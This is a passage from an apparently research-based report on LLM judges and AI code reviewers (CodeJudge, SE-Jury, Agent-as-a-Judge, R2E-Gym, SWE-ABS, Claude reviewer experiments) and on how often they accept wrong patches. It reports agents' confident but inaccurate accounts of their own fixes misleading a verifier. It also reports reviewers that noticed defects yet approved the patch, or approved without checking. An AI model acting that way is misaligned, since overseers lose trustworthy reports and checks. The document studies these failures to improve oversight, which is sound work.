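*CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) splits the judge's work into two stages to encourage "slow thinking". In the first, the model lists what the task requires, works through the code's logic and reports any requirement the code doesn't meet. In the second, it reads this report and decides whether the code is correct.

They compared this with prompting the model directly for a verdict. The table shows how often GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts matched the test results on HumanEval-X (short exercises), APPS (competition problems) and BigCodeBench.

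| Prompt | HumanEval-X | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.2% | 40.3% | 41.7% |
| Two-stage | 73.1% | 57.0% | 54.6% |
| Plain, with a reference answer | 76.0% | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| Two-stage, with a reference answer | 80.6% | 68.3% | 74.6% |

The second stage helped in every case, by 5 to 17 points. But the plain prompt was a weak baseline, because without a reference answer it did worse than random guessing on two of the three benchmarks. On HumanEval-X and BigCodeBench, giving the plain prompt a reference answer helped more than adding the second stage did.

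Switching to a better model helped about as much as switching from the plain prompt to the two-stage one. On HumanEval-X without a reference answer, the correlation between GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts and the test results rose from 0.39 with the plain prompt to 0.50 with two stages. With Llama-3-70B and the same two stages, the correlation was 0.62.

When Tong and Zhang also told the model to think step by step, its accuracy on HumanEval-X with a reference answer fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. Sometimes the model made a wrong judgment in its first sentence and then invented evidence for it. In other cases it corrected the code as it went along and may then have judged the corrected version instead of the original.

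The two-stage prompt did little for GPT-4-turbo in tests by Crupi and colleagues. Reasoning models already work in a similar way without being told to, so the prompt probably has less to add. Jiang and colleagues attribute these models' lead in pairwise judging largely to their ability to check their own work.

### Prompts, scales and reasoning effort in 2026 models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the tasks involved judging code, but the study shows how much the prompt still matters with newer models.

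In one task, the judges received the correct answers and marked 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very hard exam questions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff made 60 judges by combining each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort (how much the model works through before answering). The shortest prompt was a bare instruction, while the longest had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and several examples.

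The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and neither the prompt nor the reasoning effort made much difference to accuracy. However, the way the researchers set the correct verdicts guaranteed a high figure. If at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed on an item, their majority verdict counted as correct. All 60 agreed on 429 items, and at least 90% agreed on another 124, so average accuracy couldn't have been lower than

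(429 + 0.9 × 124) / 600 = 90%

The prompt did affect which mistakes the judges made. Detailed prompts lowered "leniency", the share of a judge's errors that were false acceptances, by 28.9 percentage points. For a judge with 96.5% accuracy, which makes 21 errors on 600 items, that is a shift of only about six verdicts. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points, while lowering reasoning effort did not change it.

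The result for reasoning effort may not apply to code, because these judges only had to compare an answer with the correct one. A judge without a reference answer has to work out what the code does.

In another task, the judges rated how positive or how toxic a sentence was. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, their average error was 0.44 points with finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, or 0 to 100) and 0.55 with coarser ones. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average bias by up to 0.93 points, so a team that changes its judge's scale should reset the pass mark, even if the model and criteria stay the same.

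### Several prompts, one model

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SE-Jury*, combine several ways of asking the same model whether an answer is correct:

1. **Direct score.** The model scores the answer against a description of correctness.
2. **Rethink.** The model checks the reasons it gave for its direct score and adjusts the score if any were false.
3. **Equivalence.** The model assesses whether the answer behaves the same as the reference answer.
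4. **Key points.** The model lists what makes the reference answer correct, then checks the answer for each point.
5. **Tests.** The model writes tests from the task and the reference answer, then predicts whether the answer would pass. It doesn't run them.

Each strategy gives a score from 0 to 100. To choose a team of strategies for a dataset, Zhou and colleagues take 20 answers that people have already scored and try every combination of direct scoring with one or more of the other strategies. The team whose average score correlates best with the human scores then grades the rest of the dataset.

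The study used six datasets. CoNaLa, Card2Code, APR-Assess (patches) and Summary-Assess (summaries) have human scores, while HumanEval-X and APPS have tests. The baselines were seven conventional metrics, four embedding-based methods and three LLM judges, including CodeJudge. The LLM judges used GPT-4o mini.

The published paper reports average gains of 29.6% to 140.8% on the datasets with human scores, while another version of its abstract gives 34.4% to 113.0%. The published low is the gain over ICE-Score, an LLM judge that scores directly. The published high is the gain over CodeBLEU, and that gain is weak evidence on whether a jury is better than a single judge. The table gives the average of Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ, multiplied by 100, for the more relevant comparisons.

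| Grader | CoNaLa | Card2Code | Patches | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 45.6 | 70.4 | 43.5 | 33.9 |
| ICE-Score | 55.2 | 66.5 | 43.5 | 33.1 |
| Direct score | 60.1 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 36.1 |
| Equivalence | 55.6 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 21.4 |
| All strategies combined | 62.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 34.0 |
| Selected team | 63.5 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 37.3 |

The selected teams average 64.3 across the four datasets, while the best single strategy for each dataset would average 63.1. The comparison slightly favours the single strategies, because they are chosen after the results are known, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from finding a prompt that suits the task. The equivalence strategy alone did slightly better than the team on patches and very badly on summaries.

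Even the direct score did much better than ICE-Score on patches, although its prompt follows ICE-Score's design. So some of SE-Jury's lead must come from details such as the wording or the range of scores, rather than from the jury.

Twenty answers are also too few to choose reliably between similar teams. With 20 answers, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 between a team's scores and human scores has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.8. The judge's average kappa with individual people on CoNaLa fell from 0.241 in the paper's first version, which chose teams using ten answers, to 0.167 in the published version.

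The first version also has results for HumanEval-X and APPS. On 100 competition problems from APPS, the jury's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with test results, compared with at most 0.16 for the other graders. Those graders didn't include CodeJudge, which reached 0.35 on 100 APPS problems in its own paper using the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the jury's real lead may be much smaller.

Zhou and colleagues tried a larger model, DeepSeek-Chat, which raised the jury's average only from 64.3 to 64.9. They don't report how DeepSeek-Chat scored with a single prompt in that comparison, so we can't tell whether the jury still had an advantage.

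### Several models, and when a minority should win

Every member of SE-Jury is the same model, so the members are likely to share blind spots. A jury of different models might share fewer, but a majority vote can still give the wrong verdict if most of the members are too lenient.

AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs and then judge the feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that most judges almost always agreed with the feedback, whether it was right or wrong. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* therefore recommends a minority veto, which rejects an output if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This cut the maximum error to 2.8%. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human labelling reduced it to 1.2%.

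Suppose each of 14 judges rejects 30% of wrong work and 5% of correct work, and their errors are independent. If rejection required a majority of at least eight votes, the panel would reject only 3% of the wrong work, so it would be worse at catching errors than a single judge. If four votes were enough, it would reject 64% of the wrong work and only 0.4% of the correct work. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. The best threshold also depends on how lenient the judges are. With strict judges, a four-vote threshold could reject a lot of correct work.

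*Who can we trust?* proposes a method that gives more weight to the more reliable judges without using human labels. The method improved agreement with people on several language tasks, none of which involved code. Without human labels, it would be hard to detect a mistake that nearly all the judges share.

### Criteria that a person corrects

A person can also correct the judge's criteria instead of its verdicts. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, a model writes a set of criteria (a rubric) for each bug, a person reviews and corrects it once, and the LLM judge applies it to every patch for that bug. This saves the most work when each bug has many candidate patches.

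The human raters had needed to discuss most of the patches that this judge wrongly passed. A clearer rubric could settle some of these cases in advance, but it can't fix errors that come from misreading the code.

### Letting the judge open the files

Coding agents often produce whole projects, and a single prompt may not contain everything a judge needs to evaluate one. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave a judge tools for inspecting the project. The judge maps the files and their dependencies, finds the files a requirement refers to, and reads them, including images and other formats. Then it decides whether the requirement is met.

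They tested it on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements. One task was to produce images with hidden text at a particular resolution and save them in a particular folder. Three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three experts judged the results separately and then debated until they agreed. The table shows how often each judge matched that consensus when the AI judges had no record of the agents' actions. The top row shows the score a judge would get by rejecting every requirement.

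| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain LLM judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Judge with file tools | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| One expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

On OpenHands, the plain judge was barely better than rejecting everything. The published rates imply that it accepted only 17% of the requirements that OpenHands had met and 7% of those it hadn't, for a Youden's J of 0.10. The judge with file tools accepted 89% of the met requirements and 8% of the unmet ones, for a J of 0.80. The tools hardly changed the false acceptance rate, but they let the judge find evidence that a requirement had been met.

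Zhuge and colleagues also added the components one at a time. With only the final question, the judge matched the consensus on 65.0% of OpenHands's requirements. Agreement rose as they added components that brought in new evidence, to 76.0% with a map of the project, 82.2% with file reading and 90.4% with a step that located the relevant files. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse because one mistake led to others, and a planning step was unstable.

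The tools raised the cost of the evaluation only slightly, from $29.63 with the plain judge to $30.58, but increased the time it took from 11 minutes to 118.

Access to the project should matter to frontier judges too, because even a stronger model can't tell whether a file exists without a way to look. The particular set of tools may matter less, since these projects had only hundreds of lines of code and a team could now put most of that into a single prompt. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) also objects that DevAI focuses on program execution and output format, and doesn't fully assess the engineering. A judge that can confirm a file is in the right folder may be much less reliable at judging whether the project is well designed.

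### Running tests as well as reading

A coding agent can write several patches for the same bug and submit the one that a verifier (a program or model that scores candidates) ranks highest. The usual measure is Best@K, the share of tasks for which the verifier picks a correct patch from K candidates. Best@K cannot exceed the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Their 32-billion-parameter agent wrote 26 patches for each issue, and a patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

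The test-running verifier writes new tests for the issue and runs them on every patch. It also runs the project's existing tests and discards patches that do worse on them than other candidates. The reading verifier reads the issue, the patch and the agent's record of its work, including its thoughts, without running anything. It then gives a score between 0 and 1 based on the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". Jain and colleagues made both verifiers by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder models, using a 32-billion-parameter model for the test-running verifier and a 14-billion-parameter model for the reading verifier.

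| How the patch is chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Reading verifier | 42.8% |
| Test-running verifier | 43.7% |
| Both verifiers | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among 26 | 64.4% |

A perfect verifier would have gained 30 points over a single attempt. Each verifier alone gained 8 or 9, and the two together gained nearly 17.

The combination worked because the verifiers had different weaknesses. Many of the new tests did not reproduce the bug or failed even on the correct solution. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones, which left many ties. The reading verifier rarely produces ties, but it can be misled by the agent's account of its own work. In one case, it accepted a wrong patch while giving the most weight to passages where the agent said the fix worked. Showing the verifier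 only the patch, without the record of the agent's work, lowered the share of issues solved from 42.8% to 37.6%.

To combine them, Jain and colleagues keep only the patches with the highest reading scores, then add each patch's reading score to the number of new tests it passes. A hypothetical issue with three candidates shows the effect:

| Patch | Correct? | Tests passed | Reading score | Total |
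|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 8 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| B | No | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| C | No | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Patches A and B pass the same number of tests, while the reading verifier scores C highest, perhaps because the agent described C confidently. A has the highest total score. Since the reading score is never more than 1, it mostly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

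The same logic applies to accepting or rejecting a single patch. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, giving each a J of 0.60. If their errors are independent and a patch needs approval from both, they accept 81% of correct patches and 9% of wrong ones, and J rises to 0.72. If they always make the same errors, J stays at 0.60.

The new tests raised the share of issues the system solved to 51.0%, from 47.4% with only the existing tests and the reading verifier. Writing more tests could also be a better use of computing time than writing more patches. With 16 candidate patches, the system scored 47.6%. Adding five more patches raised the score to 48.4%, while running the test-writing model five more times raised it to 49.3%.

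These verifiers were much weaker than the best judges of 2026, so the seven-point gain over the better verifier may not hold for those judges. A frontier model that reads code well makes fewer errors for tests to correct, but it still makes some, and running the code can expose them.

Results from Deng and colleagues suggest one way that running the code could improve the verdict. On harder contest problems, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected about 20% of correct programs, but it could find a failing input for 92% of the wrong ones. If a rejection counted only when the program failed on the judge's input, false rejections would disappear, because a correct program never fails a valid input. About 8% of wrong programs would get through instead of 4%, and J would rise from 0.77 to about 0.92. However, this requires knowing the right output for each new input. Contest problems come with trusted solutions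 that can supply it, but a new feature in a real project usually doesn't.

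## How often frontier reviewers accept patches that are wrong

Most teams run a project's tests before anyone reviews a patch, so an AI reviewer is most useful when it catches wrong patches that the tests miss. A plausible-but-wrong patch passes a benchmark's tests but fails stronger ones. It counts as a success on the benchmark, and a team relying on the same tests might merge it.

### Why wrong patches pass SWE-bench Verified

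SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and an issue, changes the code, and succeeds if the result passes certain tests, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the model never sees these tests, which are of two kinds. Some fail on the original code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The rest should pass both before and after the patch, to check that it hasn't broken anything else.

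"Verified" refers to a screening described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Professional developers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, three to each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. The main purpose was to remove problems on which a correct patch could fail, but the screening missed some. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them.

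Tests can also be too weak. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not to separate every correct fix from every wrong one. Some tests don't run all the code that a patch affects, and others run it only with inputs that don't expose the mistake.

One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, though they would fail if the password were a number.

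### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write better tests in four steps:

1. The model reads the issue, the official fix and the developers' tests, then writes new tests for unusual cases. It loosens any test that depends on a detail of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it. The model writes more tests for any of these lines that the tests don't yet run.
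3. The model writes "mutants", altered versions of the official fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the official fix.
4. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches by the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

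Tests based on the official fix may reject a good patch that solves the problem differently. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 issues and corrected this fault in 53 of them. If they had left out those 53 issues instead, the stronger tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, about 15%. That is still a lot of wrong patches, but the lower figure shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as wrong.

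### Testing three Claude reviewers

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used SWE-ABS to test Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reviewers. Opus is the strongest of the three and Haiku the cheapest. All three reviewed the same 90 patches, which various coding agents had written for Django issues. Every patch had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to the final labels.

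The reviewers received the issue and the whole project with the patch applied. They could read files, run commands, and write and run their own tests. Combining reading with running code helped in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. The reviewers had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used for grading. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it failed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered, and to put comments on style, security or speed in separate feedback.

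Each model reviewed every patch once each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The median Opus review used 216 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 598 at medium and 1,068 at high.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Youden's J | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 0.27 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | 0.47 | 9.5 cents |
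| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 0.49 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | 0.29 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | 0.31 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 0.42 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 0.16 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, whereas the best judges Deng and colleagues tested accepted 3% to 7% of wrong contest programs. One reason is that every wrong patch here had already passed some tests, which removed the obvious failures. That can't explain the whole gap, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected most of the faulty contest programs that had passed standard tests. The rest probably comes from the tasks, since an issue, unlike a contest problem, often doesn't specify what the change should do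 in unusual cases.

These rates are rough because the sample is small. For Opus at medium effort, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is about 35% to 60%. It wrongly rejected two of 35 correct patches, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 19% for the false rejection rate.

Shen develops a coding tool that uses an AI reviewer to check every change, and Zhang is part of the same project. But the results don't make such reviewers look good, and the team published its data and registered its plan for the Opus experiment before running it. The Sonnet and Haiku comparisons are exploratory because the team chose the hypotheses for them after seeing the data.

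### Where the gains from effort levelled off

Raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches, while going from medium to high caught only one more. Shen and colleagues had decided in advance to treat medium effort as good enough if its false acceptance rate was at most 15 percentage points above that of high effort. The difference was 1.8 points, with an interval from −6.5 to 10.8, so medium effort met that standard. It saved 20% per review, less than the 30% they had wanted.

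The smaller models gained more from high effort. Sonnet caught six more wrong patches at high effort than at medium, and Haiku caught seven more. But Haiku did especially poorly at medium, where it also rejected seven of the 35 correct patches. The best setting for one model may not be the best for another, even within the same family.

Low effort also makes the false rejection rate misleadingly low. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus did no visible reasoning, and it accepted all 18 patches. Twelve were correct and six were wrong. A reviewer that approves without checking will never reject good work, so those 12 correct verdicts are weak evidence of skill.

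Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium effort and rejected 27 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus. However, it rejected twice as many correct patches as Opus and gave two unusable replies, which the study counted as rejections. Opus's J was 0.09 higher, but the interval for the difference included both a large advantage for Opus and a small one for Haiku.

### What a reviewer does to the patches a team accepts

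More than half the patches in the experiment were wrong, which is not what a team would usually face. Shen and colleagues counted how many of all the passing Django patches in the SWE-ABS data failed the stronger tests, and got 1,162 of 6,973, or 16.7%. With no reviewer, 83.3% of the patches would therefore be correct. After a reviewer, the share is

correct share of accepted patches = (correct patches accepted) / (correct patches accepted + wrong patches accepted)

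For Opus at medium effort, this gives

(0.833 × 0.943) / (0.833 × 0.943 + 0.167 × 0.473) = 0.909

or 90.9%. Low effort would give 87.5% and high effort 91.2%.

In a batch of 1,000 such patches, 833 would be correct and 167 wrong. Opus at medium effort would accept about 785 of the correct patches and 79 of the wrong ones, and reject the other 48 correct and 88 wrong ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from about 17% in the whole batch to about 9% among those accepted, but about one rejection in three would be a mistake. A team that discarded every rejected patch would lose the 48 correct ones. If a person checked the rejections instead, they would have 136 patches to examine rather than 1,000.

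All 1,000 reviews would cost about $95, or just over $1 for each wrong patch stopped. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, raising Opus from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. In this batch, those figures would be roughly $1.50 and $8.50, because a smaller share of the patches (16.7%) is wrong. Both are small compared with the cost of a developer's time, so the better argument for medium effort is that high effort showed almost no extra benefit.

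The result also depends heavily on which agent writes the patches. If half of them were wrong, only 66.6% of those the same reviewer accepted would be correct. This assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same for every agent, which may not be true if stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### Whether the wrong patches were really wrong

After collecting the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight labels went from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail of the official fix that the issue didn't specify. The other three went from correct to wrong because the team found an input that the official fix handled and the patch didn't.

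Changing labels after seeing the verdicts can bias a study in favour of the reviewer, and here it does make Opus look somewhat better. Under the original labels, Opus accepted 72% of wrong patches at low effort and 55% at both medium and high, and it rejected 10% to 17% of correct patches. The label changes did not alter the conclusions about effort.

It is harder to tell whether the issue required what the failing test checked. In the password example, the issue called for a new way of passing the password and, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, did not mention numbers. A careful maintainer might still want the patch to handle them, but a reviewer who read only the issue could reasonably accept it.

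Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 make this judgment for the wrong patches. It decided that the issue required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test because they became wrong only when the team rechecked the labels. Without the 32 disputed patches, the shares of wrong patches accepted are as follows, calculated from the published counts:

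| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 57% | 39% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 52% | 48% | 39% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 74% | 52% | 48% |

Reviewers still accept fewer wrong patches at higher effort, but only 23 wrong patches remain. The study no longer establishes that high effort beats low effort for any of the models, or that medium effort is about as good as high for Opus. This is partly because the sample is smaller, so it doesn't show that effort makes no difference.

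Opus at medium effort accepted 17 of the 32 disputed patches and rejected 15. If all 32 were correct, the 17 acceptances would no longer be errors, but the 15 rejections would be. Its false rejection rate would rise from 6% to 25%, and Youden's J would fall from 0.47 to about 0.36.

The figure of 32 is uncertain because Opus judged whether mistakes by Claude models, including its own, were excusable, and nobody checked its answers. People who know Django would need to review these cases before anyone could state a reliable rate of false acceptance.

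### Defects the reviewers noticed but let through

A reviewer can correctly reject a wrong patch for a bad reason. Shen and colleagues had two Claude models compare each rejection of a wrong patch with the defect that made the patch wrong. Of the 205 rejections, 146 identified that defect, 23 partly identified it, and 36 cited something else. Some of those 36 may have identified a different real defect.

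In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect in its feedback but passed the patch anyway. It decided that the defect wasn't serious enough to reject the patch or wasn't part of the task. Some of those decisions may have been right, given how many of the tests were disputed.

The written feedback can therefore be more useful to a team than the verdict. At medium effort, Opus rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and 21 of those rejections fully named the defect. Another 12 reviews named it but accepted the patch. A team that read all the feedback would have had a description of the defect for 33 wrong patches (60%), but would have had to sort those descriptions from other comments. No person checked the classification of the reviews behind these numbers.

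Rejections were usually easy to check. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 gave a specific input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run. Checking them would not prevent every false rejection, though. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 described a real defect that the official fix also had. A test could confirm that such a defect existed, but not whether the patch should have fixed it.

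### Fixes the model remembered

Django is a popular public project, and the official fixes were available long before these models existed. To test what Opus had memorized, Shen and colleagues gave it only the text of each issue and told it to write the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the issue, and all of them for 38 of 67 issues.

Remembering the right answer might seem to make a reviewer better, but Opus accepted more wrong patches on the issues whose fixes it fully remembered:

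| Effort | Fix fully remembered | Fix partly remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 54% |
| Medium | 64% | 27% |
| High | 57% | 31% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may approve a patch because it resembles the fix Opus remembers, instead of checking the patch against the issue. Alternatively, the issues with well-remembered fixes might be harder to review. The groups are small, and when the team repeated the memory test, nine of the 67 issues changed group.

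A model reviewing a team's private code would never have seen the fix. Based on the table, it might accept fewer wrong patches, but it would also lack the same kind of general knowledge that the model has of Django, which could make it a worse reviewer. The study can't show which effect is larger.

### How companies use AI reviewers

Anthropic does not rely on a single AI verdict. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe how changes reach users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which now writes about 90% of its own code:

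1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without the first agent's conversation.
2. When the author opens a pull request, automated tests run again. Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. A failed test or an unresolved finding blocks the change.
3. A classifier assesses the risk and requires approval from two people, one person or nobody. Some parts of the code always need a person.
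4. After another round of tests, Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the company then releases it gradually.
5. The author and an engineer on duty watch for problems. They can switch off a feature or undo the change.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how many wrong patches the AI reviewer accepts. A change counts as reverted only if someone notices a problem and undoes it, and several layers of checking could have contributed to the fall. The number of reverted changes can also rise while the share falls. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would be reverting 20% more changes than before.

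The rates Shen and colleagues measured may not apply to this system, which uses many agents and costs much more. Anthropic sells a similar service at an average price of $15 to $25 per review (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 2026), compared with about 12 cents for Opus at high effort in the experiment. No published comparison seems to show how many more wrong patches the expensive version catches.

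Customers can also give an AI reviewer less authority than Anthropic does. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the service by default posts its findings without approving or blocking anything. The version that developers run themselves has an effort setting. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that low effort shows only the highest-confidence findings, while higher settings add less certain ones. Choosing a level therefore partly means trading missed bugs against false alarms.

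More rounds of review can cause problems too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), says the team now stops after three rounds and tells the author to rethink the change.

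The post's main objection is that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is a Claude model, so they may all miss the same bugs. The developer had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of these 51 reviews, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. But the 51 reviews covered few separate changes, one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs may have been added between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

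Even two models from the same family don't miss exactly the same patches. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort together rejected 34 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus alone. The pair would still have accepted the other 21, and using both would have meant rejecting between four and six of the 35 correct patches instead of two. No one has tested whether a model from another company would do better on these patches.

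A team can run an AI reviewer alongside its existing process before letting it approve anything. *Claude Ship*, Anthropic's page for a product that includes automatic approvals, recommends starting in "observe mode", where Claude posts its decisions without acting on them, and enforcing those decisions once they match the team's reviewers. This measures agreement with human reviewers, who may miss the same plausible but wrong patches. Testing the AI reviewer on past changes that later caused trouble measures false acceptance more directly. paddo reports that Anthropic keeps a collection of such changes for its own reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's model, prompt or tools that doesn't improve its score on past incidents.

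## Whether a judge can tell which of two agent versions is better

A team with a new version of its coding agent usually wants to know whether it beats the current one. The cheap way to find out is to run both versions on the same issues and have one judge grade all the patches. Even if the judge is wrong about many patches, the better version will still score higher as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both, though the measured difference will be smaller than the real one.

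A judge's errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the two versions. They can then exaggerate a gain, hide it, or make the worse version look better. Statisticians call these errors differential, and call errors that occur at the same rate for both versions non-differential.

### How changed error rates distort a difference

Suppose an agent's true success rate rises from 60% to 70%. The judge accepts 90% of correct patches from both versions. It accepts 40% of the old version's wrong patches but 50% of the new version's, perhaps because the new mistakes are harder to spot. The judged success rates are

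old version: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

new version: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.78

The measured gain of 8 points is close to the true gain of 10 only because the judge accepted wrong patches at a higher rate. With unchanged error rates, it would have accepted only 75% of the new patches, and the measured gain would have been 5 points.

The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Write the new version's judged rate as what the old error rates would have given, plus the effect of the changes in those rates. With the old error rates, the judged rate rises by J for every point of true improvement, where J is Youden's J for the old version. So

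judged difference = J × true difference + δ

δ = (change in share of correct work accepted) × p + (change in share of wrong work accepted) × (1 − p)

where p is the new version's true success rate. In the example, J is 0.5 and δ is 0 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.08.

When J is positive, J × true difference has the same sign as the true difference, but δ can have either sign. The table keeps the old version as above and varies the new one.

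| New version's true success | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | True gain | Judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 40% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 0 points | 4 points |
| 70% | 80% | 40% | 10 points | −2 points |

If a new version is no better but its mistakes are more convincing, the judge scores it 4 points higher. If the judge instead fails to recognise some of the new version's correct patches, a real improvement of 10 points looks like a small decline. The closer two versions are in quality, the more of the judged difference comes from δ.

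### Reusing the old version's error rates

A team that knows its judge's error rates can try to correct for them:

estimated success = (judged rate − share of wrong work accepted) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a correction, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the error rates. Measuring those rates requires agent work whose results are already known, so a team may measure them only once, on the current version, and reuse them for the next.

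In the example, this gives the right answer for the old version, (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 60%. For the new version it gives (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 76%, which is 6 points too high. The corrected gain is therefore also 6 points too high, while the uncorrected gain was off by only 2. The correction removes the shrinkage, which had been offsetting δ, and divides δ by J, which turns 3 points into 6.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from real data in which the judge favored the less accurate model. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09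 on Gemma's.

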